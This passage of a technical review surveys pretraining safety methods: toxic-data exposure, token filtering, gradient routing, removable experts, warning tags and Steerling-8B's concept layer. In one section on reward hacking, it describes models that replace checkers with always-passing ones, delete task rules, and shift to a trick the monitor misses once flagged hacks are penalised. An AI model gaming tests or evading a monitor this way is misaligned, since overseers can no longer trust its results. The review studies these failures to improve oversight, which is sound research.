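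The 4chan text reduced toxicity far more with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0. After supervised fine-tuning, the clean model scored 39.3 and 28.0, and the 10 per cent model scored 37.6 and 25.8. The 4chan text raised the loss by 0.02 nats in the DPO models and 0.03 in the fine-tuned ones. With both methods, toxicity was lowest at 10 or 15 per cent 4chan text and rose again at 20 per cent.

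Li and colleagues don't explain the difference between the methods. One plausible reason is that DPO shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. A clear representation of toxicity could help the model distinguish the rejected responses from the preferred ones, but it is less useful when the model only imitates good examples. Testing this would require checking how DPO changed the toxicity direction.

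On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO also offered a better trade-off than steering for the 10 per cent model. DPO scored 13.0 with a loss of 2.73, while medium steering scored 14.3 with a loss of 2.85. On ToxiGen, weak steering had both a lower toxicity score and a lower loss than DPO, so neither method is clearly the best way to use the improved representation.

### How far the experiment supports the conclusion

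Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so a loss of clean text can't have caused the changes. But the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, by up to 28 per cent. To check for this, they compared the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after the same number of training tokens. Accuracy was 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text, 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent and 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent, so general capability didn't depend much on the mixture. They report no such check for the probes or the steering, so extra training might account for part of those gains. It probably doesn't account for all of them, because toxicity under steering rose again when the share of 4chan text went above 10 per cent, even though the number of tokens kept growing.

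Besides toxicity, 4chan posts differ from web pages in other ways, such as slang, length and subject, and a model can lower its loss by recognizing any of these differences. Because the probes had to work on ToxiGen's machine-generated statements rather than on forum posts, they are less likely to have detected only the style of 4chan. Still, the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same amount of harmless forum text, which would have shown whether the toxicity itself was responsible.

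Before steering, the toxic text did little harm to capability. The average score on eight standard benchmarks was 51 or 52 per cent for every mixture. With 10 per cent 4chan text, the largest change was on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 58 to 50 per cent. But accuracy was 57 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan text, so the drop may be noise. The steered models' capability was measured only by their loss on web text, which might not reflect damage to particular skills.

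Such small models, which score only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on MMLU, may also be a poor guide to how large ones respond. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that larger models tolerate poor data better. They trained models repeatedly on the same sample of web pages, with and without common quality filters. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did best with none. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model even benefited from most of the mixtures that included extra pages with their words in random order. If the same is true of toxic text, it could harm a large model's general performance less than it harmed OLMo-1B's. However, these filters target quality rather than toxicity, and a larger model might also gain less from toxic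 text, since it may represent toxicity well without extra examples.

Adding toxic text also makes the model more toxic unless someone intervenes. Inference-time intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains them can turn the steering off and run the more toxic base model. This is a serious drawback when the weights are public. A developer that keeps them private can steer every response, but then depends on the steering never failing.

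### Later tests with other kinds of harmful text

No one appears to have published a direct replication with raw toxic text in a larger model. The closest later experiments add different material and mostly measure behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of training on stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave badly. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, and for one model they added synthetic documents of this kind, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the added documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on scenarios like those in the documents, and left it at 40 per cent on others. After supervised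 fine-tuning and DPO, the model with the added documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that the process Li and colleagues described may be responsible, but they did not use probes or steering to test this.

Timing seems to matter, since the model remained more misaligned after post-training when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining. Good examples also worked much better than bad ones. Documents about AI systems that behave well reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent before post-training. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the model without added documents. The good examples lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some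 of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers harmful content more broadly and does examine representations. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added examples of refusals and harmful web text that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, either from the start of training or after 20 or 60 per cent of it. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful prompts. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text better when the rewritten material was added earlier, but only slightly unless the training text also contained markers for harmful content. Average benchmark scores were 37.2 per cent with the material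 present from the start and 36.1 per cent with safe text alone.

This supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful content to recognize it. It doesn't show that the content has to be raw, since the rewritten text also taught the model how to respond. Introducing this material earlier also meant including more of it, so the probe results can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

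Whether exposure helps may depend on what the developer wants to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate in *Deep Ignorance* that it helps with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge, but not with specialist facts that come from a small subset of documents. They argue that filtering can be a robust safeguard for such facts. Experiments on medical knowledge also suggest the opposite of those on toxicity.

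## Filtering medical text out, or confining knowledge to removable weights

Li and colleagues found toxicity easier to suppress in a model that had trained on more of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed a subject from the training text and checked whether the resulting models could still recognize it. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for subjects such as bioweapons. They aimed to make the models as bad as possible at medicine while keeping them good at everything else, including biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with medicine.

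### Hiding tokens instead of whole documents

Most filters keep or discard whole documents, but medical passages appear in documents on many subjects. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, yet about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. Filtering by document therefore discards non-medical text and leaves many medical passages in.

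To label individual tokens, the researchers selected about 600 directions whose descriptions concerned medicine from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these directions. Neighbouring tokens that activated at least one also counted, so that the label covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Running this procedure over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. Its labels differed from the originals on 11 per cent of tokens.

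They then compared two treatments. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text but gives the model no feedback on its predictions of them:

$$L = -\sum_t m_{t+1}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $m_{t+1}$ is 0 if the next token is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical tokens as context, so knowing something about a disease can help it predict the ordinary words that follow. *Token removal* also replaces each medical token in the input with a marker for hidden text, which takes away that remaining predictive value.

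Rathi and Radford calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers as a filtered one. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match token removal and about 1/30 to match document filtering. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so on medical text the largest model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters after token removal, and one with 330 million after document filtering. By this measure, both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

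The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free answers were often nonsense, and one gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. In tests with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training.

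Developers of biological models already filter their data in a similar way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The paper leaves open whether the trend with model size seen in language models also holds for biological models.

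### What the filtered models could still recognize

If the toxicity results carried over to medicine, the filtered models would be worse at recognizing medical text and harder to control when it came up. Rathi and Radford first fitted linear probes to separate medical tokens from others, using about 2 million labelled tokens. The probes did worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered models of the same size, but the gap narrowed with scale and was marginal in the largest models.

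Next they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing harmless questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. This problem depended partly on the form of the refusal, since the document-filtered model rarely refused harmless questions when trained to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

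The researchers also fitted probes for a finer distinction, between papers on neurology and papers on infectious disease. These probes did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, although all the models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text. Document filtering did not have this effect, presumably because it left many medical passages in the training data. This test used only models with 61 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether the gap would narrow with scale, as it did for the broader distinction.

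Token filtering therefore leaves an overseer with a coarse boundary around the missing subject. That is enough for a model that should refuse everything inside the boundary, but not for a monitor that has to allow a question about flu vaccines and stop one about making flu spread more easily, or for a developer who has filtered out two subjects and wants different rules for each. That developer can still use the filtering classifier to screen requests without relying on the model's activations.

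Screening also remains necessary because a filtered model can still use information supplied by a prompt or a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* reports this for models trained without hazardous biology text.

### Why medicine and toxicity gave opposite results

Rathi and Radford think that recognizing a filtered subject is easier than recognizing toxicity. A model that has hardly trained on medical tokens can separate them from other tokens because they are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without it has still seen the words, and has to represent what the text means to recognize toxicity.

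The probes for neurology and infectious disease support this explanation, since both subjects were unfamiliar to the token-filtered models and a probe could not use familiarity to tell them apart. The refusals also support it, because token removal, which hides medical tokens from the model completely, led to many more refusals than loss masking, which leaves them visible as context. A more direct test would be to run the medical probe on a harmless subject that was also missing from the training data. If the probe responds mainly to unfamiliarity, it should often flag that subject too.

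*Deep Ignorance* instead distinguishes specialist knowledge, which filtering can keep out, from tendencies such as toxicity, which a model may need to see examples of to avoid. Its experiments trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered using a list of terms from texts on hazardous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. The filtered models did badly on questions relevant to biological weapons but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. By contrast, the researchers found that prompts containing examples of unwanted behaviour could still bring it out in models that another team had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness.

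The distinction remains speculative, because the evidence for it comes from comparing separate projects that used different models, filters and tests. Nobody has yet filtered both kinds of text from the training data of otherwise identical models.

The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns what a model can recognize and the other what it can do. The difference would matter for precise knowledge expressed in everyday words, such as the exact steps for talking a bank's staff into resetting a stranger's password. The distinction in *Deep Ignorance* implies that filtering should keep a model from learning the steps. But if Rathi and Radford are right, the model would also be poor at recognizing a conversation in which someone was following them, because none of the words would be unfamiliar. Filtering would then leave an overseer worse off if they wanted the model to notice such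 conversations.

### Steering updates into weights that can be switched off

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also discards more harmless text. For example, when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 per cent of its target, more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

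Another approach is to train on all the text but control which weights learn from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 under the name *gradient routing*. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as removable weights, $\theta_{\text{rem}}$. The others are the core weights, $\theta_{\text{core}}$. Training text falls into three groups: text that a classifier confidently assigns to the target subject, text that it confidently assigns to other subjects, and unlabelled text. With a learning rate $\eta$ and ordinary gradient descent, the updates are

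$$(\Delta\theta_{\text{rem}},\,\Delta\theta_{\text{core}}) = -\eta\times\begin{cases}(\nabla_{\text{rem}}L,\;0) & \text{target subject}\\[2pt] (0,\;\nabla_{\text{core}}L\,|_{\theta_{\text{rem}}=0}) & \text{other subjects}\\[2pt] (\nabla_{\text{rem}}L,\;\nabla_{\text{core}}L) & \text{unlabelled.}\end{cases}$$

On text about the target subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the removable weights. On text about other subjects, the removable weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer can set the removable weights to zero permanently, or keep them in a second version for trusted users such as medical researchers.

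The first test used a 64-million-parameter model and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The removable part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 neurons. The second test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Shilov and colleagues compared the Wikipedia model with one trained without biology articles and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given loss on general subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Its loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment lay between those of the two filtered models, so it kept some of the neighbouring knowledge that the stricter filter removed.

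Gradient masking slowed learning, and the model's final loss on general subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 or 6 per cent less compute. Both filtered models did better than the ordinary one on these subjects, because they used the compute saved by skipping biology to train on other text. Fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge much more slowly after filtering or gradient masking than after conventional unlearning.

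### Learning from mislabelled text

Gradient masking has its main advantage over filtering when some labels are missing. In the Spanish test, Shilov and colleagues moved a share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. When that share was 20 per cent, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they switched off the removable weights, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the core had learned as much Spanish as it normally would from less than 1 per cent of the missed text. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them as usual.

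This leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent until more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models across the tested range of 8 to 64 million parameters. Masking again slowed learning. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model forgot Spanish almost as completely as a model trained on perfectly filtered text, but its English only matched what a model trained with a 99 per cent accurate filter had reached after 80 per cent of its training.

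The core may learn so little Spanish because encoding it there a second time would reduce the loss only slightly. Once the removable weights have learned Spanish from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues had proposed a related effect, *absorption*, in which most of the update from an unlabelled example goes to the removable weights. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found some evidence for this. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the removable weights than English text did. But the two languages produced changes of similar size in the core, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

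*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers added a separate removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Developers can switch the modules on or off in any combination, so one training run provides 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering took five runs to produce five. When every training example was labeled, switching off a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

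When half the labels were missing, switching off the modules left less knowledge of the removed subjects than filtering did. Roland and colleagues scored each version by how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same loss on those subjects, so a lower score means that less of the knowledge remained. The filtered models scored 0.85, and the model with its modules switched off scored 0.60. Much of that remaining ability probably comes from general language skills, which help a model predict text on any subject.

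Unlike filtering, confining knowledge to removable weights keeps it in a known place, where an overseer can still use it. A developer could serve the reduced model to the public and screen requests with the complete one, which has trained on the whole subject and should be able to make the finer distinctions that token filtering lost. But these two projects measured removal almost entirely by loss, which doesn't show how well probes for such distinctions would work.

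### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same principle to models that had already learned the hazardous material. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

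The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router picked more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training updated the router on both kinds of text, but updated the new experts only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text. During this training, the router could not pick the new experts for general text. Extra terms in the loss pushed the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep other tokens away from them. Finally, the researchers removed the new experts and used a conventional unlearning method to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remained in the rest of the network.

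They tested the result on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the biology results, with MMLU scores as a measure of general knowledge. The columns with and without the new experts both show models after the clean-up.

| Model | WMDP biology, original | With new experts | Without them | MMLU, original | With new experts | Without them |
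|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% |

Putting the new experts back into Qwen3.5 restored nearly all the hazardous knowledge, so the method had moved it rather than destroyed it. The move was less complete in Intern-S2. Before the clean-up, removing the new experts lowered its WMDP score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, so much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model. The unlearning step accounted for most of the remaining drop. As a check, Jin and colleagues removed the same number of original experts at random, and the score stayed at about 79 per cent.

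General knowledge scores on MMLU fell 4 to 6 points below those of the original models. Ten subjects in biology and health make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall. Rathi and Radford saw the same kind of loss near the boundary, but it was larger here. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores less, but Gemma 4's accuracy on school maths problems dropped from 71 to 54 per cent. Ordinary further training brought it back to 70 per cent.

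The router's choices might also be useful for monitoring. On hazardous biology text, it gave the new experts 65 to 76 per cent of the weight, compared with at most about 20 per cent on general text. An overseer could read this share without fitting a probe. The signal was weaker for cybersecurity, at 35 to 47 per cent. The signal would also need testing on harmless biology text, because if it rises for any text about viruses, it would be as coarse as the boundary that filtering leaves.

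### Confining reward hacking

The other October extension concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with flawed scoring, with a monitor that caught only some kinds of reward hacking. They added two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model, and deleted one of them after training. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable adapter, at double strength, and all other attempts updated both. They also trained the other adapter alone on separate tasks so that it would keep working by itself.

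In one test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return its solution and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor recognized only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of attempts, and the monitor missed all of these. With gradient routing, the complete model used the first trick in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, all cheating fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. A control run with both adapters but no routing still cheated in roughly 22 per cent of attempts.

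Routing avoided the second trick because the monitor's verdict never affected the reward. The model had no incentive to hide its cheating, and since the first trick already earned full marks, it never took up the others. This explanation doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacking, and the labels marked only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts. The comparison uses only one training run per method, and models trained with most methods, including the control without routing, rarely cheated without that prompt.

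Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence that absorption was responsible. In exploratory tests on small models, they did not see the clear separation of gradients between the adapters that Shilov and colleagues had found. Models trained with routing also often scored lower on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed, and a model that learns to cheat on every attempt never produces an honest solution for training to reinforce. The method also fails if what the removable adapter learns from flagged cheating doesn't generalize to the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

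## Teaching named concepts during pretraining: warning tags and Steerling-8B

A developer can train a model to recognize a chosen concept by labelling the pretraining text and making the model predict the labels. If a label marks dangerous passages, a model that represents danger predicts the label better, so encoding the concept lowers the loss even if it hardly helps to predict ordinary words. Filtering and gradient routing control what a model learns about a subject and which weights store it, but they don't train the model to recognize a chosen concept. Next-latent prediction also adds a target to pretraining, but labels let the overseer choose which concepts to teach.

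### A warning token in unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues used a single label of this kind in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They graded web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. They inserted a special warning token, or tag, at random positions in passages that counted as unsafe, in a quantity equal to 5 per cent of each passage's length. Safe passages never contained the tag. The method grew out of conditional training, in which a model learns from labelled text. Maini and colleagues credit Korbak and colleagues (2023), who pretrained models of about 100 million parameters using human preference scores and found that these models produced less toxic text than fine-tuned models did.

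In an unsafe passage, the next token is the tag about 5 per cent of the time, and in a safe passage it never is. A model that recognizes unsafe text can therefore predict the tag better. But once one tag has appeared, the model can expect more without understanding the text. Over a whole passage, then, recognizing the content saves at most the entropy of the label,

$$H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

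where $q$ is the share of passages that are unsafe. If 1 per cent of passages are unsafe and each has 500 tokens, the saving is at most 0.056 nats per passage, or about 0.0001 nats per token. That is small, but it is over 200 times the predictive value of the water-poisoning concept in the earlier example.

The tag can also guide generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with a few likely tokens, and keeps the extensions with the highest overall probability. Before making that selection, Safe Beam Search checks how likely the model is to produce the tag immediately after each extension, and discards the half with the highest tag probabilities. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 2 and 4 per cent, it discards the last two, however fluent they are. The filter only compares candidates with one another, so it still keeps half of them when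 all are harmful.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and added their interventions one at a time. Besides the tag, they used unsafe text that another model had rewritten to explain the risks, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong. After pretraining, every model went through safety training and then fine-tuning on school maths problems, which often weakens the effects of safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the final model complied with.

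| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same with refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| All of these with the warning tag | about 8% | – |

Adding the tag only during fine-tuning left the attack success rate at about 30 per cent, so including it in pretraining mattered. Inserting it at 3 or 10 per cent of positions worked less well than at 5 per cent. It is unclear how much of the drop from 20 to 8 per cent came from training with the tag and how much from Safe Beam Search. The benchmark results also leave out the tagged model. The other interventions had almost no effect on the average benchmark score, although accuracy on the maths problems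 fell from 7.0 to 4.7 per cent.

These are measurements of behaviour, so they don't show that the model represented harm more clearly. Sam and colleagues' probes are more direct evidence, since early exposure to rewritten harmful text noticeably helped the probes only when the data also contained markers of this kind.

### A list of 33,000 concepts

A single warning tag marks text as possibly unsafe without showing why. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained its language model Steerling-8B to recognize about 33,000 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and Atlas, the system that labelled its training text.

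Atlas began with 6.6 million documents from the web, academic writing, mathematics, code and other sources, split into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 250 tokens. An open language model described each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases covering its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million distinct phrases, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. They discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a small classifier to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens.

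The finished list has 33,732 labels. Almost all describe content, and science accounts for 38 per cent of them. The researchers also wrote short lists by hand, with about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment.

A language model rated the classifier's labels 2.9 out of 5 for relevance on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. To test whether the names meant anything to people, Madsen and colleagues showed annotators only the words most typical of each concept's chunks. For a sample of 100 concepts, annotators rated the words as a recognizable concept in 55 per cent of responses and as incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, annotators rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50.

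### The concept layer

The architecture follows the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. For instance, a bird classifier might have to identify the species from its own estimates of wing colour and beak shape. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, explains that a strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy because it discards useful information that no named concept covers. Hybrid versions add a side channel for that information, but the concepts then explain the answer less completely.

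Steerling-8B is a hybrid. At each position, the transformer produces its final activations $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. One small network converts these into a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each named concept. Another produces similar values $u_j$ for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, whose meaning is left for training to settle. Each concept also has a learned direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The layer adds up the directions, weighted by their values, and calculates what is left over:

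$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u.$$

It then passes $\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$ to the output matrix. The score for a token $y$, whose row in that matrix is $W_y$, is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "The tribunal ordered the tenant to pay the ___", and we compare two candidates, "rent" and "fine". The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as the layer's. The concept "rental agreements" has a value of 0.9 and "court rulings" has 0.8.

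| Contribution to the score | "rent" | "fine" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rental agreements | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Court rulings | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Remainder $\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.8 | 4.2 |

With only these two candidates, the model gives "rent" a probability of 83 per cent. If an overseer sets "rental agreements" to zero and changes nothing else, the score for "rent" drops to 3.1 and its probability to 25 per cent. The overseer can use the table to see why the model preferred "rent" and to calculate the exact effect of this edit.

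Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into $\bar h$ gives $\bar h=h$, so when nobody intervenes, the layer's output equals its input. The layer splits the activations into parts without removing any information. How much the named parts contribute to the prediction depends entirely on training.

### What each loss term rewards

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It handles text in blocks of 64 tokens and can use context on both sides of a gap within a block. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it teaches the model what a missing word looks like. They can then hide a word in a prompt and measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $\tilde x$ is the text with those tokens hidden, the main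 loss is

$$L_{\text{LM}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde x)\Big].$$

The concept loss trains the named values. Atlas labels whole chunks, so nobody knows which token expresses a concept. The model therefore combines its values for concept $c$ at the hidden positions $t$ of a chunk into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, and compares that with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if the classifier assigned the concept and 0 otherwise:

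$$P_c=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t}),$$

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\begin{cases}\log P_c & \text{if } y_c=1\\ \log(1-P_c) & \text{if } y_c=0.\end{cases}$$

For example, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. One confident token is enough to satisfy a positive label.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for whatever the named ones leave out. If $\hat k^{*}$ is the sum of the directions of all concepts that the labels mark as present, the target for the unnamed part is $h-\hat k^{*}$:

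$$L_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\lVert \hat u_t-(h_t-\hat k^{*}_t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The independence loss discourages the unnamed part from repeating what the named part already contains. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the values of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ at all hidden positions, with their averages subtracted, and let $d$ be the number of activations. The loss is

$$L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(|M|-1)}\lVert\Psi^{T}\Phi\rVert_F^2 ,$$

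which is zero when the two parts have no linear correlation. They could still share information in a nonlinear form. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unnamed concepts' network, and the total is a weighted sum:

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{indep}}.$$

Two further measures keep the model from bypassing the named concepts. Training randomly drops values from the remainder $\varepsilon$, at a rate of 10 per cent and later 30 per cent, so the model can't rely on it. Training also replaces $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{*}$, always at first and about half the time by the end of pretraining. Without this replacement, the main loss might push a value labelled "sports" to carry extra information, such as the gender of the people in the text, a problem researchers call leakage.

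### Steering needed its own training

The pretrained Steerling-8B responded poorly to steering, even though directions that a model uses in every prediction ought to steer it well. Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the activations as the model wrote short texts, and a language model graded the texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The combined score was 1.02 for steering and 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. Steering was weak on less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never activated at any strength.

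The researchers concluded that the model had never met an injected concept in training and had no reason to respond to one. In mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, they injected directions at tokens known to express the concept and added two more losses:

$$L_{\text{respond}}=-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log k_{c,t},\qquad L_{\text{express}}=-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal T_c}p_t(y).$$

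Here $I$ is the set of injected positions and $\mathcal T_c$ is the set of tokens typical of concept $c$. The left-hand loss rewards the model for activating the injected concept, and the right-hand loss rewards it for using words that express that concept. In a test, adding these losses raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and hardly changed benchmark accuracy. After the full mid-training run the score was 1.15, about the same as prompting achieved with the earlier model. Steering with the model's own directions therefore offered no clear advantage over prompting in this test, though steering can also suppress a concept.

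Suppressing a concept could make unrelated words more likely. Subtracting the direction for academic publishing made publishing words less likely, but it boosted words such as "breakpoints", whose vectors pointed the opposite way. The researchers now subtract a concept's contribution only from tokens that the concept would have made more likely.

### What the layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its share shrinks as the rest of the network grows, because the list of concepts stays the same length. It was 89 per cent in the smallest experimental models and would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models.

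To find out whether the layer does more harm as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. For each type they found the lowest loss at several compute budgets $C$ and fitted the curve

$$L^{*}(C)=a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

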